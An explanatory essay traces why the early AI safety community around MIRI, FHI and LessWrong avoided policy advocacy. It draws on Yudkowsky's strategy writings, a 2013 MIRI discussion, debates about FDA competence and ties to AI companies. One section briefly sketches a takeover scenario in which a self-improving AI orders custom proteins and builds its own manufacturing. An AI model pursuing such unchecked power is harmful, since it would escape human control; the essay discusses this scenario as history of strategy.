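# Why the early AI safety community avoided politics and policy advocacy

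## Who the early AI safety community were, and what they avoided

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety, as used here, is the effort to keep AGI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. A few people took up the problem in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone in universities or government thought it serious, and for about two decades most of those who joined them kept away from politics. They wrote papers and blog posts, held conferences, started research institutes and trained younger researchers. Very few of them lobbied a legislature or campaigned in public for a law on advanced AI. "Policy restraint" here means that choice, whether they intended to stay out of politics permanently or only for a time. Much of the community abandoned it in 2022 and 2023, and its members have argued ever since about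 whether it was prudent or a serious mistake.

### The people and their institutes

Most of the early AI safety community came from two overlapping groups, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists wanted to reason and decide better, and they gathered around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Yudkowsky persuaded many of them that an AGI built without great care would probably kill everyone. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Their movement took shape in Oxford around 2010, largely through the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and focused first on global poverty. Many of its members later decided that the risk from AI mattered more, and they brought money to work on it.

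The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the oldest of the institutes. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. He started it to build AGI, but soon turned to how to make AGI safe. It settled in Berkeley, California, and for most of its history its staff did mathematical work on how to make an advanced AI keep to goals that people would endorse. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on clear thinking, developed alongside it.

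The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg (2024), a former FHI researcher, recalls in his memoir *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI was one of several concerns until Bostrom's chapter on it grew too long for the book he was writing and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Oxford closed it in April 2024 after years of friction with the philosophy faculty. The Oxford and Berkeley groups knew each other well from the start. LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI started in 2006, and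 Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017 brought people worried about AI together with leading AI researchers. The field's largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and that was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It funded FHI on a much larger scale than FHI's first backer, the Oxford Martin School, which had given £1.3 million over the six years from 2006. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg notes that the money behind the second grant was then the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty.

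Even so, very few people were involved. Sam Clarke's overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (January 2022), includes a guess that around 60 people worldwide were working on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects, counting both researchers and those who dealt with officials. The field also had little standing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe".

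### Advocacy, research, advice and office

Policy advocacy means trying to get a government to adopt a particular measure, through lobbying, public campaigning or electoral politics. The early community treated it differently from three related activities that are easily confused with it.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman were doing policy research when they built a mathematical model at FHI of a race in which rival AI developers might cut corners on safety to finish first. They studied how the race works and what might improve it, but didn't ask any government to act. A researcher who explains the model to a minister at the minister's request is giving private advice. If she then presses the minister to sign a treaty limiting the race, and gets newspapers and other members of parliament to do the same, she is an advocate. If she takes a post in the ministry and drafts the treaty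 herself, she is working inside government, with the job's authority and any limits it places on what she can say publicly.

Clarke sets out a finer division with five stages: research into which broad goals are worth having, research into plans for reaching them, drafting concrete proposals, advocacy, and implementation by civil servants or companies. Advocacy in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* is rather quiet work and means working out who should make a request, to whom and when. By early 2022, Clarke could already point to a few cases. Several effective altruist organisations had sent the European Union comments on its draft AI Act, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had urged a commitment to keep AI out of the command systems for nuclear weapons.

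These activities overlap in practice, since an adviser chooses what to tell the minister and a research paper may end in a recommendation. But the distinction is needed because the community avoided some of them much more than others. It was most reluctant to campaign publicly or lobby for binding rules. Research into policy became respectable in the community by about 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a Governance of AI Program at FHI that grew into the institute's largest team. Members of the community also gave officials a small amount of private advice through most of the period.

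People who held back gave four main arguments:

- A small group of able researchers could solve the technical problem without having to win over the millions of people a political movement needs.
- Governments were too incompetent to handle so unfamiliar a danger well.
- Officials who did grasp what AGI could do might race to build it.
- Nobody yet knew which policies would help, so research had to come first, a view for which Carrick Flynn, then at FHI, claimed a "wide consensus" in 2017.

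A person could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others, and they imply different behavior. Not knowing what to ask for is a reason to delay advocacy only until somebody works that out, whereas distrust of governments is a reason to avoid it altogether.

### How common the disposition was

Much of the evidence comes from people looking back after the mood had changed. In mid-2023 a long-time LessWrong reader posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) there, asking why nobody had spent the previous ten or fifteen years preparing to persuade the public and politicians. One person replied that people around MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong had more or less actively resisted any push for mass persuasion. Offering a caricature of their reasoning, the writer guessed they believed that technical insight was what counted, and that other communication would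 take time from it and corrupt the community's thinking. A man who had run volunteer outreach projects for two and a half years replied that the movement had many thinkers and few doers, and that the thinkers had so little faith in public discussion that they sometimes discouraged the doers from trying.

These are a few people's impressions, but at least one event supports them. In 2022 a group ran a prize contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. An organiser wrote in the same thread that the contest had been very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed like politics and advocacy, although the organisers had planned no political outreach. The organiser added that the reaction had put off people who wanted to do such work. So the norm still held on the site a few months before ChatGPT came out.

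For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, several academics, and the head of the American branch of PauseAI, a protest group. McLean worked from a standard list of questions but varied the wording and let the conversation wander. He ended by asking whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes.

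Three of the 17 named the neglect of public opinion and policy. They said most people in AI safety had long considered governance a dead end, and had thought the only hope was to solve the technical problem themselves and trust that whoever built the first AGI would use the solution. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded the course provider BlueDot Impact, attributed this to a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, too little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, the PauseAI organiser, thought people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work, and had reasoned their way to the conclusion that it was also the best way to save the world.

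Bernardi's reasons match arguments that rationalists made openly. Elmore, who had left research for campaigning, makes a claim about motive that can't be settled by an interview. Her claim also doesn't show that the arguments were wrong, since a person may enjoy mathematics and still be right that lobbying would have failed.

The count of three out of 17 is weak evidence of how many people thought neglecting policy was a mistake. McLean warns that such a count means only that at least three people held the view and thought it important enough to raise; the other fourteen may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it. More people raised other complaints, with nine citing too much abstract theory and eight citing insularity. Three people also thought it was a mistake to advocate a pause in AI development, which does not suggest a community united in regret at having stayed out of politics.

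The choice of interviewees is a bigger difficulty. McLean looked for variety of opinion and background, for seniority, and for people he could easily reach, and he does not claim that they represent the field. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but no one from MIRI took part. McLean acknowledges this in *Big Picture AI Safety* and says he approached some of its staff but none was available. The interviews therefore leave out the group whose members had most to say in defence of restraint. One reader objected that most of the interviewees were from, or close to, the big AI companies and Open Philanthropy. All the interviews also took place after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and most took place after governments had begun to respond. They are decent evidence of what some insiders came to think, but not of what share of the community believed in restraint in 2012 or 2017.

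### People who did not hold back

FLI never fitted the pattern. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, without asking governments for anything. That July it published a second letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 it backed *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small killer drones, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. This was the kind of public campaigning that rationalists distrusted, but it targeted a particular class of weapon. FLI was not yet asking any state to limit the development of AGI. The campaign therefore shows that some people in this community were willing to do politics, but not whether they would have done so over AGI, the issue that worried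 them most.

In Britain, the researchers who did engage with policy did so by giving advice. Sandberg says that FHI's members wanted to reach policymakers from the beginning, and that their parent school encouraged this by repeatedly asking how their research could change anything. In 2014, FHI researchers wrote a report on unprecedented technological risks with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had started in 2012. The same year, Ord and Nick Beckstead of FHI contributed a piece on existential risk from new technologies to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. A 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk came out of a workshop with the Finnish foreign ministry. Over the years, Parliament invited eight people from FHI to present,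 and several junior researchers were seconded to government.

The community's contacts with governments became more significant after the pandemic began. Researchers from FHI and Cambridge joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2021 to write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a government minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and the British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* (2020) to the General Assembly. Sandberg admits that his history is biased and incomplete, and a former insider has reason to remember the successes. But the dates and documents are easy to check, and they show that not everyone in the community shunned governments. Much of this advice concerned catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics,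 and little of it was advocacy for a specific rule on advanced AI.

Some of the community also worked in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former FHI researcher, co-chaired the task force that wrote the American government's strategic plan for AI research in 2016. A contributor to the 2023 thread said people worried about AI began deliberately moving to the capital around 2015. Another, who had lived there for about eighteen months, knew ten or twenty people in AI policy well and had met perhaps a hundred, most of them active since before 2022. They had ordinary jobs in think tanks and government, and most spent little time on LessWrong.

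That last detail helps explain how a community with so many exceptions could get a reputation for avoiding politics. Jan Kulveit, a research fellow at FHI in Oxford, answered the same question. He blamed a shortage of staff for most of what FHI had left undone, and said that much of its work had been the kind of preparation the questioner wanted, but that people on LessWrong hadn't seen it. He guessed that in 2019 the prevailing opinion on the site would have been that Ord's engagement with the UN was a "most likely useless waste of time". Kulveit was a colleague of Ord's, writing four years later, and he cited no posts to support this, but it fits what others in the thread remembered of the Berkeley circle. The questioner replied that he was revising his picture of the community, because he had thought LessWrong was its centre and apparently it wasn't.

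## Why a small technical project looked better than a political movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest early case for a small technical project in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for surviving advanced AI by how many people have to go along with them:

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody's cooperation, so a single defector or a small group can wreck it.
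- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a parliament, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular task done.

Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, but that majoritarian ones sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to spend. Supporters must build a movement from nothing, make it a recognised force in public policy and then defeat the factions that oppose it. Success also depends heavily on events outside their control and on whether the public was already willing to listen. Yudkowsky warned that history books make this look easier than it is, since historians write about the movements that changed something and ignore the far larger number that didn't. He wrote that anyone unwilling to devote their whole life to such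 a campaign shouldn't bother, and that one life wouldn't be enough. In his view, raising a hundred million dollars would be hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

The warning about history books is sound, but it also applies to research, because most ambitious research programmes fail and few people read about the failures. Raising a hundred million dollars is easier than changing world politics, but nobody knew whether that sum, or any sum, would produce a safe AGI.

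### If one careless project is enough

Yudkowsky also argued that even a successful majoritarian strategy would protect people only if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of safe AIs could hold off a minority of unsafe ones. Under those conditions, ordinary law would help a good deal. A legislature could require researchers to publish their safety plans, for example, or penalise those whose AIs caused harm. Some people would still be careless, but society would survive their mistakes as it survives crime.

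He expected these conditions to fail, because he thought an AI's intelligence would probably jump sharply once it could improve itself. In one of his scenarios, a machine works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones by courier and has its own molecular manufacturing about a week later. If a single AI can do that, persuading most developers to be careful isn't enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 projects are each 95% likely to be careful, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 are careful is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 82%.

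A local strategy avoids this problem if the first safe AI is powerful enough to stop any unsafe AI that comes later. Then only one group has to build a safe AI, but it must succeed on its first try and before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought that if safe AIs couldn't provide this protection, researchers would keep building AIs until one was fatal.

This reasoning is weakest in its treatment of law. A parliament can pass a statute with only a majority, and police and inspectors then enforce it on everyone. So a campaign that wins over a majority can in principle get close to universal compliance, which voluntary persuasion can't. How close depends on how easily people can hide the forbidden activity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting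 new insight. If so, a few clever people with ordinary computers might build it without inspectors finding out. They also thought the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantage it gives, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, so they put research on safe AI first. They did not dismiss politics altogether, and listed methods for international cooperation and for avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win among the research worth starting.

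The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from a few companies with very large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count. That makes enforcing limits on AI more plausible than it looked in 2010, though some people in the community still expect superintelligence to depend more on ideas than on computing power.

Yudkowsky had a fallback in case he was wrong about sudden jumps. If AI improved gradually, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs safe, and the technical work would still be useful. He was right about the technical work, but by his own account a political movement takes decades to build, so people who wait until gradual progress is obvious before starting one will start too late.

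### "Just go do it"

On 27 October 2013 three outsiders questioned Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, about this strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later led Open Philanthropy. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript, which records the reasoning given at the time.

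When asked what MIRI was doing and why, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." That meant finding people who could map the theoretical problems to be solved before a safe AGI could be built, and raising the money to pay them. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he also had other reasons for favouring technical work. He thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design the systems, that technical work attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and that academics took more notice of it.

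Yudkowsky agreed with the objection that a technical solution is worth nothing unless whoever builds the AI adopts it. He had never had much hope of handing an AGI project a set of results thirty years later that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked from the start with far more concern for safety than any existing AI project had. He said this did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he was gathering people mainly to do the research themselves rather than to influence others.

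Muehlhauser then raised what he called a reasonable and very common objection to that answer: how would a team at a nonprofit build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one? Yudkowsky described his attitude instead of answering the question. He said that he didn't process things in those terms, and that he looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for any group that Yudkowsky trained personally. He thought it needed a large, decentralised field of brilliant academics, on the scale of string theory, and that MIRI should be trying to create one. Yudkowsky said he would find that far more attractive if he could picture how everyone might learn to build a safe AGI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser similarly worried that rivals could use published safety research to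 build AGI. On this view, a movement was dangerous even if it was academic rather than political.

These answers show how much depended on MIRI, or a group very like it, building the AI. If one careless project can end the world, every project that gets close has to adopt the safety research. Publishing that research and hoping others use it is therefore, in Yudkowsky's terms, a unanimous strategy. Building the AI first avoids the need for everyone to cooperate, but it requires a small charity to finish before the whole industry.

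MIRI's plan also requires everyone else to trust the charity. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued against the plan since 2004, did so again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He thinks that a small team working fast and in secret cannot know that it has checked its design well enough. Cryptographers have published security proofs that any researcher in the field could attack, and learned years later that a hidden assumption was false. He also says that nobody wrote down a fair process for deciding how such a powerful machine should be governed. Dai believes it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

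One person in the same discussion replied that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, though they described their reply as a quarter devil's advocacy. They argued that a large, bureaucratic international project would be more democratic, but it would still roll out a poorly understood machine that most people didn't want, and its leaders would still end up with enormous power. This is a fair defence of the plan against leaving the work to a different builder, but a weaker one against trying to stop everyone from building, which the plan's supporters had ruled out mainly because they thought it impossible.

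### Would a president read the letter?

Late in the conversation, Karnofsky suggested that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often after a government had taken control of it. Yudkowsky answered with the case of Leo Szilard, the physicist who in the 1930s tried to get people to take the nuclear chain reaction seriously. Szilard had to win over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then get Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, who paid attention. Yudkowsky thought this "totally wouldn't happen nowadays".

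Karnofsky and Amodei offered counterexamples. Officials had paid some attention to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, although this was very unlikely. NASA took seriously both asteroids and the chance that colliding space debris would make low orbit unusable. Amodei said that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million, but conceded when Yudkowsky pressed him that it had taken more than a letter. Karnofsky thought it wasn't that hard to get powerful people's backing once someone told them that a technology had military implications.

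Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are easier to understand than others. From easiest to hardest, he ranked asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, molecular nanotechnology and unsafe AI, and he thought governments stopped understanding the dangers somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. He could imagine politicians giving eminent AI researchers $100 million for an AI to fight terrorists, but he doubted that anyone could explain to the politicians why the AI had to have the right goals. Amodei objected that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky could believe that some officials understood the danger, perhaps one person on a committee.

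The two sides were partly arguing about different things. In the cases of Church's $100 million and Roosevelt's atomic programme, a government agreed to build something. These cases show that scientists can get a president's attention, but not that they can persuade a president to hold back, which is what AI safety would need. The DARPA case is closer, since an agency reportedly did hold back, but it is a single example recalled from memory in a conversation. MIRI's summary of the meeting recorded the result as a disagreement. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind safety, and Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

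He would have been much more optimistic about civilisation's response if he had expected a series of AI disasters of steadily increasing size, which people could plot on a chart, but he did not expect the world to get those warnings. His low opinion of governments and his belief in sudden jumps therefore supported each other, and someone who rejected the forecast had less reason to share his pessimism. MIRI itself later moved into policy work and public campaigning.

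### Politics as a danger to clear thinking

Many rationalists also disliked politics for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. They most often cited Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a short post from February 2007. He argued that humans evolved in small bands where being on the losing side of a political dispute could be fatal, and that people therefore treat political arguments as soldiers. They support every argument for their side and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like treason. His practical advice was only that writers teaching a lesson about reasoning should not illustrate it with a current party dispute, because readers will start fighting about the example and miss the lesson. He said he was not asking people to be apolitical.

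The post gives advice about how to run a discussion and contains no argument that lobbying fails. LessWrong nevertheless turned it into a norm, which grew to cover things the post did not mention. In 2022, for example, a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk upset people on the site, though it involved no party or bill. A more defensible reason for the wider norm is that a community whose main asset is thinking clearly about a strange problem has more to lose from tribal loyalty than a trade union does, and campaigners face pressure to defend weak arguments that help their side. But a group that never argues with outsiders can also go wrong, because nobody tells it which of its assumptions sound absurd.

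In May 2007 Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who then wrote on the same blog as Yudkowsky, gave advice that rationalists often repeated. In "Policy Tug-O-War" he pictured public policy as a space with many dimensions, in which the political parties pull on a few ropes. Someone who joins a team can hardly move the rope and has little reason to think she knows better than everyone else which way it should go. She would do better to pull it sideways, towards a change neither team has thought about. Few people will resist, and since few have studied the matter, she is more likely to have found a real improvement.

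Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", by pushing for policies the parties aren't already fighting over, is a method for doing politics, though people used it as a reason to stay out. It suited AI fairly well, because for most of the period no party had a position on AGI and almost any proposal would have qualified. On Hanson's reasoning, the time to act was before the parties took sides. But he also said that the person pulling needs a secure position and a relevant audience, which favours an adviser whom officials already trust over a public campaign. A loud campaign might also have turned AI into another issue for the parties to fight over.

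A liking for independent action went along with this. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and rationalist blogger, defended it in general terms in *Against Multilateralism* (2019). She distinguished actions that one person or a small group can take without consulting anybody from those that need many people's approval. Her example of the former is the Scandinavian right to roam, which lets anyone walk across another person's land without asking, provided they don't disturb it. She thought people were too suspicious of independent action, even when it appears to do good. The right to roam is easy to defend because a walker harms nobody, but it is much harder to argue that a group needn't ask before building a machine powerful enough to overrule every other AI project, since the group would be deciding for everyone on Earth.

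Effective altruists had their own reasons for avoiding politics. When critics urged them to work for political change, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered in "Beware Systemic Change" (2015) that political causes are much harder to judge than mosquito nets, so clever and generous people could end up working for something harmful. Opponents also spend money to counter political donations, while nobody does so to counter donations against malaria. The movement also wanted donors and recruits from every party. American charities lose their tax exemption if they back a candidate, though they may lobby within limits. These are good reasons to avoid elections and divisive causes, but much weaker reasons not to tell a legislative committee about a risk on which the parties haven't yet divided.

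### Keeping the companies friendly

By the 2020s hardly anyone expected MIRI to build AGI. A few companies were plainly ahead, and a technical solution would matter only if they used it. People who had put their hopes in research therefore needed good relations with those companies.

Alexander set out this reasoning in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2022. He compared AI safety to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and rationalists and effective altruists had supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic had recently raised. Readers most often asked him why the movement didn't oppose the companies or press for regulation.

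He gave several reasons for caution. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to public criticism, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. The companies also funded good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and they might stop if the movement turned hostile. Safety teams also had to recruit from the thousands of AI researchers outside the companies, who were mostly neutral or mildly friendly. Hostility might lead those researchers to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Finally, friendly companies might agree to temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

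Alexander admitted that he had invented the dates. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be enough to make even a careless company's AI safe. His argument therefore works only if the delay is short, and he offered no evidence that it would be.

The argument about shame also works much better against boycotts and protests than against law, because a law that restricts Facebook and OpenAI equally doesn't give Facebook the lead. Alexander saw this and was less hostile to regulation than people sometimes remember. He noted that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He would even have accepted a law that let only three big companies research AGI and made them do it slowly, though as "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea. He thought the biggest problem with regulation was China,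 where American law doesn't apply.

Critics disputed the value of the alliance itself. Four months later, Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, listed Alexander's reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought the people around her had been wrong to take so little interest in slowing AI down, though she stressed that she saw only one part of the community. A former climate activist, commenting on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, made the more damaging point that the companies leading the feared race had all been founded in the name of safety. If so, the movement was protecting the lead of firms that had helped start the race. Alexander had told the same history and thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, but he still judged the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

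The evidence is mixed on what safety researchers gained by staying friendly with AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits researchers inside the leading companies with securing significant computing power for alignment research, which outsiders could not have got. It also reports the worry that companies use such work as "safetywashing", a respectable cover for building more powerful models at full speed. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who came from environmental campaigning, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative.

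Shared hopes may have shaped the alliance between safety researchers and the people building AI more than self-interest or friendship did. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, observes that both groups mostly wanted the same future, a technological utopia that AI would help create. Few environmentalists see oil as a way to reach the future they want. Someone who wants AGI to arrive, but later and more safely, will find it easier to advise its builders than to campaign against them.

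## Judgments of government competence before the pandemic

In 2013, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain to politicians why an AI needed the right goals. His doubt reflected a wider pessimism among rationalists, many of whom thought that governments handled even familiar problems badly. Governments had done almost nothing about AGI by then, so they drew their evidence from other fields, mainly medicine and economics. Their favourite example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug.

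### Why a drug regulator errs towards delay

The argument came from free-market economists. A drug regulator can approve a bad drug or keep a good one off the market. Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University argued in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), written for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, that the first mistake harms the agency far more. Newspapers can name the people a bad drug killed. When a good drug is kept off the market, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Tabarrok said those it would have saved lie in an "invisible graveyard". He and the economist Daniel Klein also wrote in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* that nobody can sue the agency's reviewers, but congressional hearings and television exposés can humiliate them.

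Suppose a heart drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 10% chance of killing 1,000. Approving it saves 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800 lives a year on average. An official whom the public blames only for deaths the drug causes can expect blame for 100 deaths a year if she approves it and none if she waits. Another trial might be worth some delay, because it could reveal that the drug kills, but even an intelligent and careful official in her position has reason to wait longer than patients would want.

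An article from the Independent Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, estimates that the FDA's late approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, caused 50,000 or more early deaths in America. Klein also collected economists' published opinions of the agency in *Quotations*, which lists 16 economists under definite support for significant loosening. He found only three who took the opposite view. Klein was himself a critic of the agency and listed only economists who had chosen to write on the subject, so the list can't show what the profession as a whole thought.

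Scott Alexander, a working psychiatrist, wrote in *Fish* (2014) about Lovaza, a prescription fish oil that cost $300 a month when a health food shop sold much the same thing for $30. Patients took Lovaza because their insurance paid for it and doctors felt safe prescribing it. His hospital's pharmacy stocked hundreds of rare drugs but no melatonin, a common sleep aid, because no company had taken it through the official process. He joked that if potatoes cured cancer, a company would soon sell an approved extract for $6,000 a dose. He wrote mostly with affection about the drug companies, which he thought were doing a service by getting useful substances into a strange system.

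### The fish oil case

Alexander's best-known example concerns babies born with guts that can't digest food, whom hospitals keep alive by dripping nutrients into a vein. The standard American fluid got its fat from soybean oil, and many babies on it developed liver disease, which killed some of them. Europe had Omegaven, a fluid made with fish oil. In *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, a 2021 essay mostly about Covid-19 and a new Alzheimer's drug, Alexander wrote that everyone had known how to prevent the damage while the FDA forbade the solution for twenty years. He added, in capitals, that this was typical of everything the agency did.

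Readers questioned the story, and he checked it against a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital who did most to get Omegaven approved. His corrected account, *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, runs as follows:

- In 2002 Gura needed a fluid for a child with a soy allergy. The FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. Colleagues tried the leftovers on laboratory animals and found that it prevented liver disease.
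- She and her colleagues then wrote almost 20 grant proposals to study it, and every outside funder refused. Many experts were sure that the fats weren't to blame.
- In 2004 a dying baby recovered on Omegaven. The FDA gave permission for one patient after another, and in 2006 it paid for a small randomised trial, in which Omegaven cut deaths to a quarter.
- The hospital refused to run a larger trial, because doctors would have had to give some babies the fluid they thought was killing them. A trial in Hong Kong broke down when parents demanded Omegaven.
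- The manufacturer saw little profit in a cheap product for a rare disease, and applied for approval only in 2012, after Gura's team had campaigned in the press. The FDA approved Omegaven in 2018.

Alexander admitted that this reflects rather well on the FDA. Tabarrok, who had recommended the original essay in *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021), added a note that the agency now looked better, though he thought the broad outline still stood. Kevin Drum, a political blogger who had also found Gura's speech, thought the correction ruined the story. In the speech, Gura had criticised funders, journals, other doctors and the manufacturer, but not the FDA.

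Alexander answered with a thought experiment in *contra drum on the fish oil story*. He imagined a False Data Administration that must approve every news article, through a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter discovers lead in a city's water. The censors are kind to her, suggest newspapers that might pay for the studies, and eventually approve her article. Everyone at the agency has done the job well, but children have drunk lead for ten years. Alexander said the real FDA was like this. He thought its staff were clever and conscientious, and blamed a mandate that makes everything illegal until somebody has paid for years of studies.

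Drum was right that the case doesn't show officials behaving stupidly, and Alexander was right that a rule can kill people even when officials apply it sensibly. The trial that nobody could bring themselves to run is good evidence for Alexander's point. But his defence concedes a lot, because if the staff are able and the mandate is at fault, the case is evidence of a bad law, and a legislature can write a different one for AI. The evidence that Omegaven worked was also weaker than "everyone knew" suggests, since it was mainly recoveries and one small trial.

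The way the story spread also shows how rationalists acquired some of their beliefs about government. Alexander first read it in a diet book in 2014. Yudkowsky made it a central case in his 2017 book, and the journalist Kelsey Piper blogged about it in January 2018. By the time Alexander wrote his 2021 essay, he had heard the story so often that he thought he could tell it from memory. He took the details from what he called the anti-FDA blogosphere and checked only the outline.

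Defenders of drug regulation can point to thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe when it came before Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, in 1960. She refused to approve it until its maker answered her questions about safety. Doctors then discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, very few of them American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. A critic could say that the medal proves the point about incentives, since people remember the official who said no. But some benefits of regulation are as hard to see as the harm done by delay, because nobody can count the dangerous or useless drugs that companies never tried to sell because they knew the FDA would ask for evidence.

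Some critics also think the FDA is too lenient. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cost about $50,000 a year, although the best studies had not found that it helped patients. The BMJ's *Nothing is right about the approval of aducanumab—and nothing’s new* (2021) treats the decision as part of a habit of approving drugs on weak data. A reader quoted in *highlights from the comments on aducanumab* agreed with Alexander that the FDA is not too lax on average, but said Alexander had understated how bad this approval was. Alexander thought an agency could be both too strict and too lax, just as the police can ignore a stalker and then send an armed team after a marijuana grower. He cited a cost-benefit analysis by the economist Andrew Lo and colleagues, which found the FDA slightly too permissive for a few diseases and much too cautious overall.

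Carl Shulman, who had worked with both MIRI and FHI, thought rising costs and the exhaustion of easy discoveries had done more than the FDA's trial requirements to cause the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. Critics often blamed the requirements, but Shulman argued that the decline had not clearly sped up when regulation tightened. Yudkowsky reported this in a footnote to his book, where he also noted that the FDA had become faster than it used to be.

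### Why nobody inside fixes the problem

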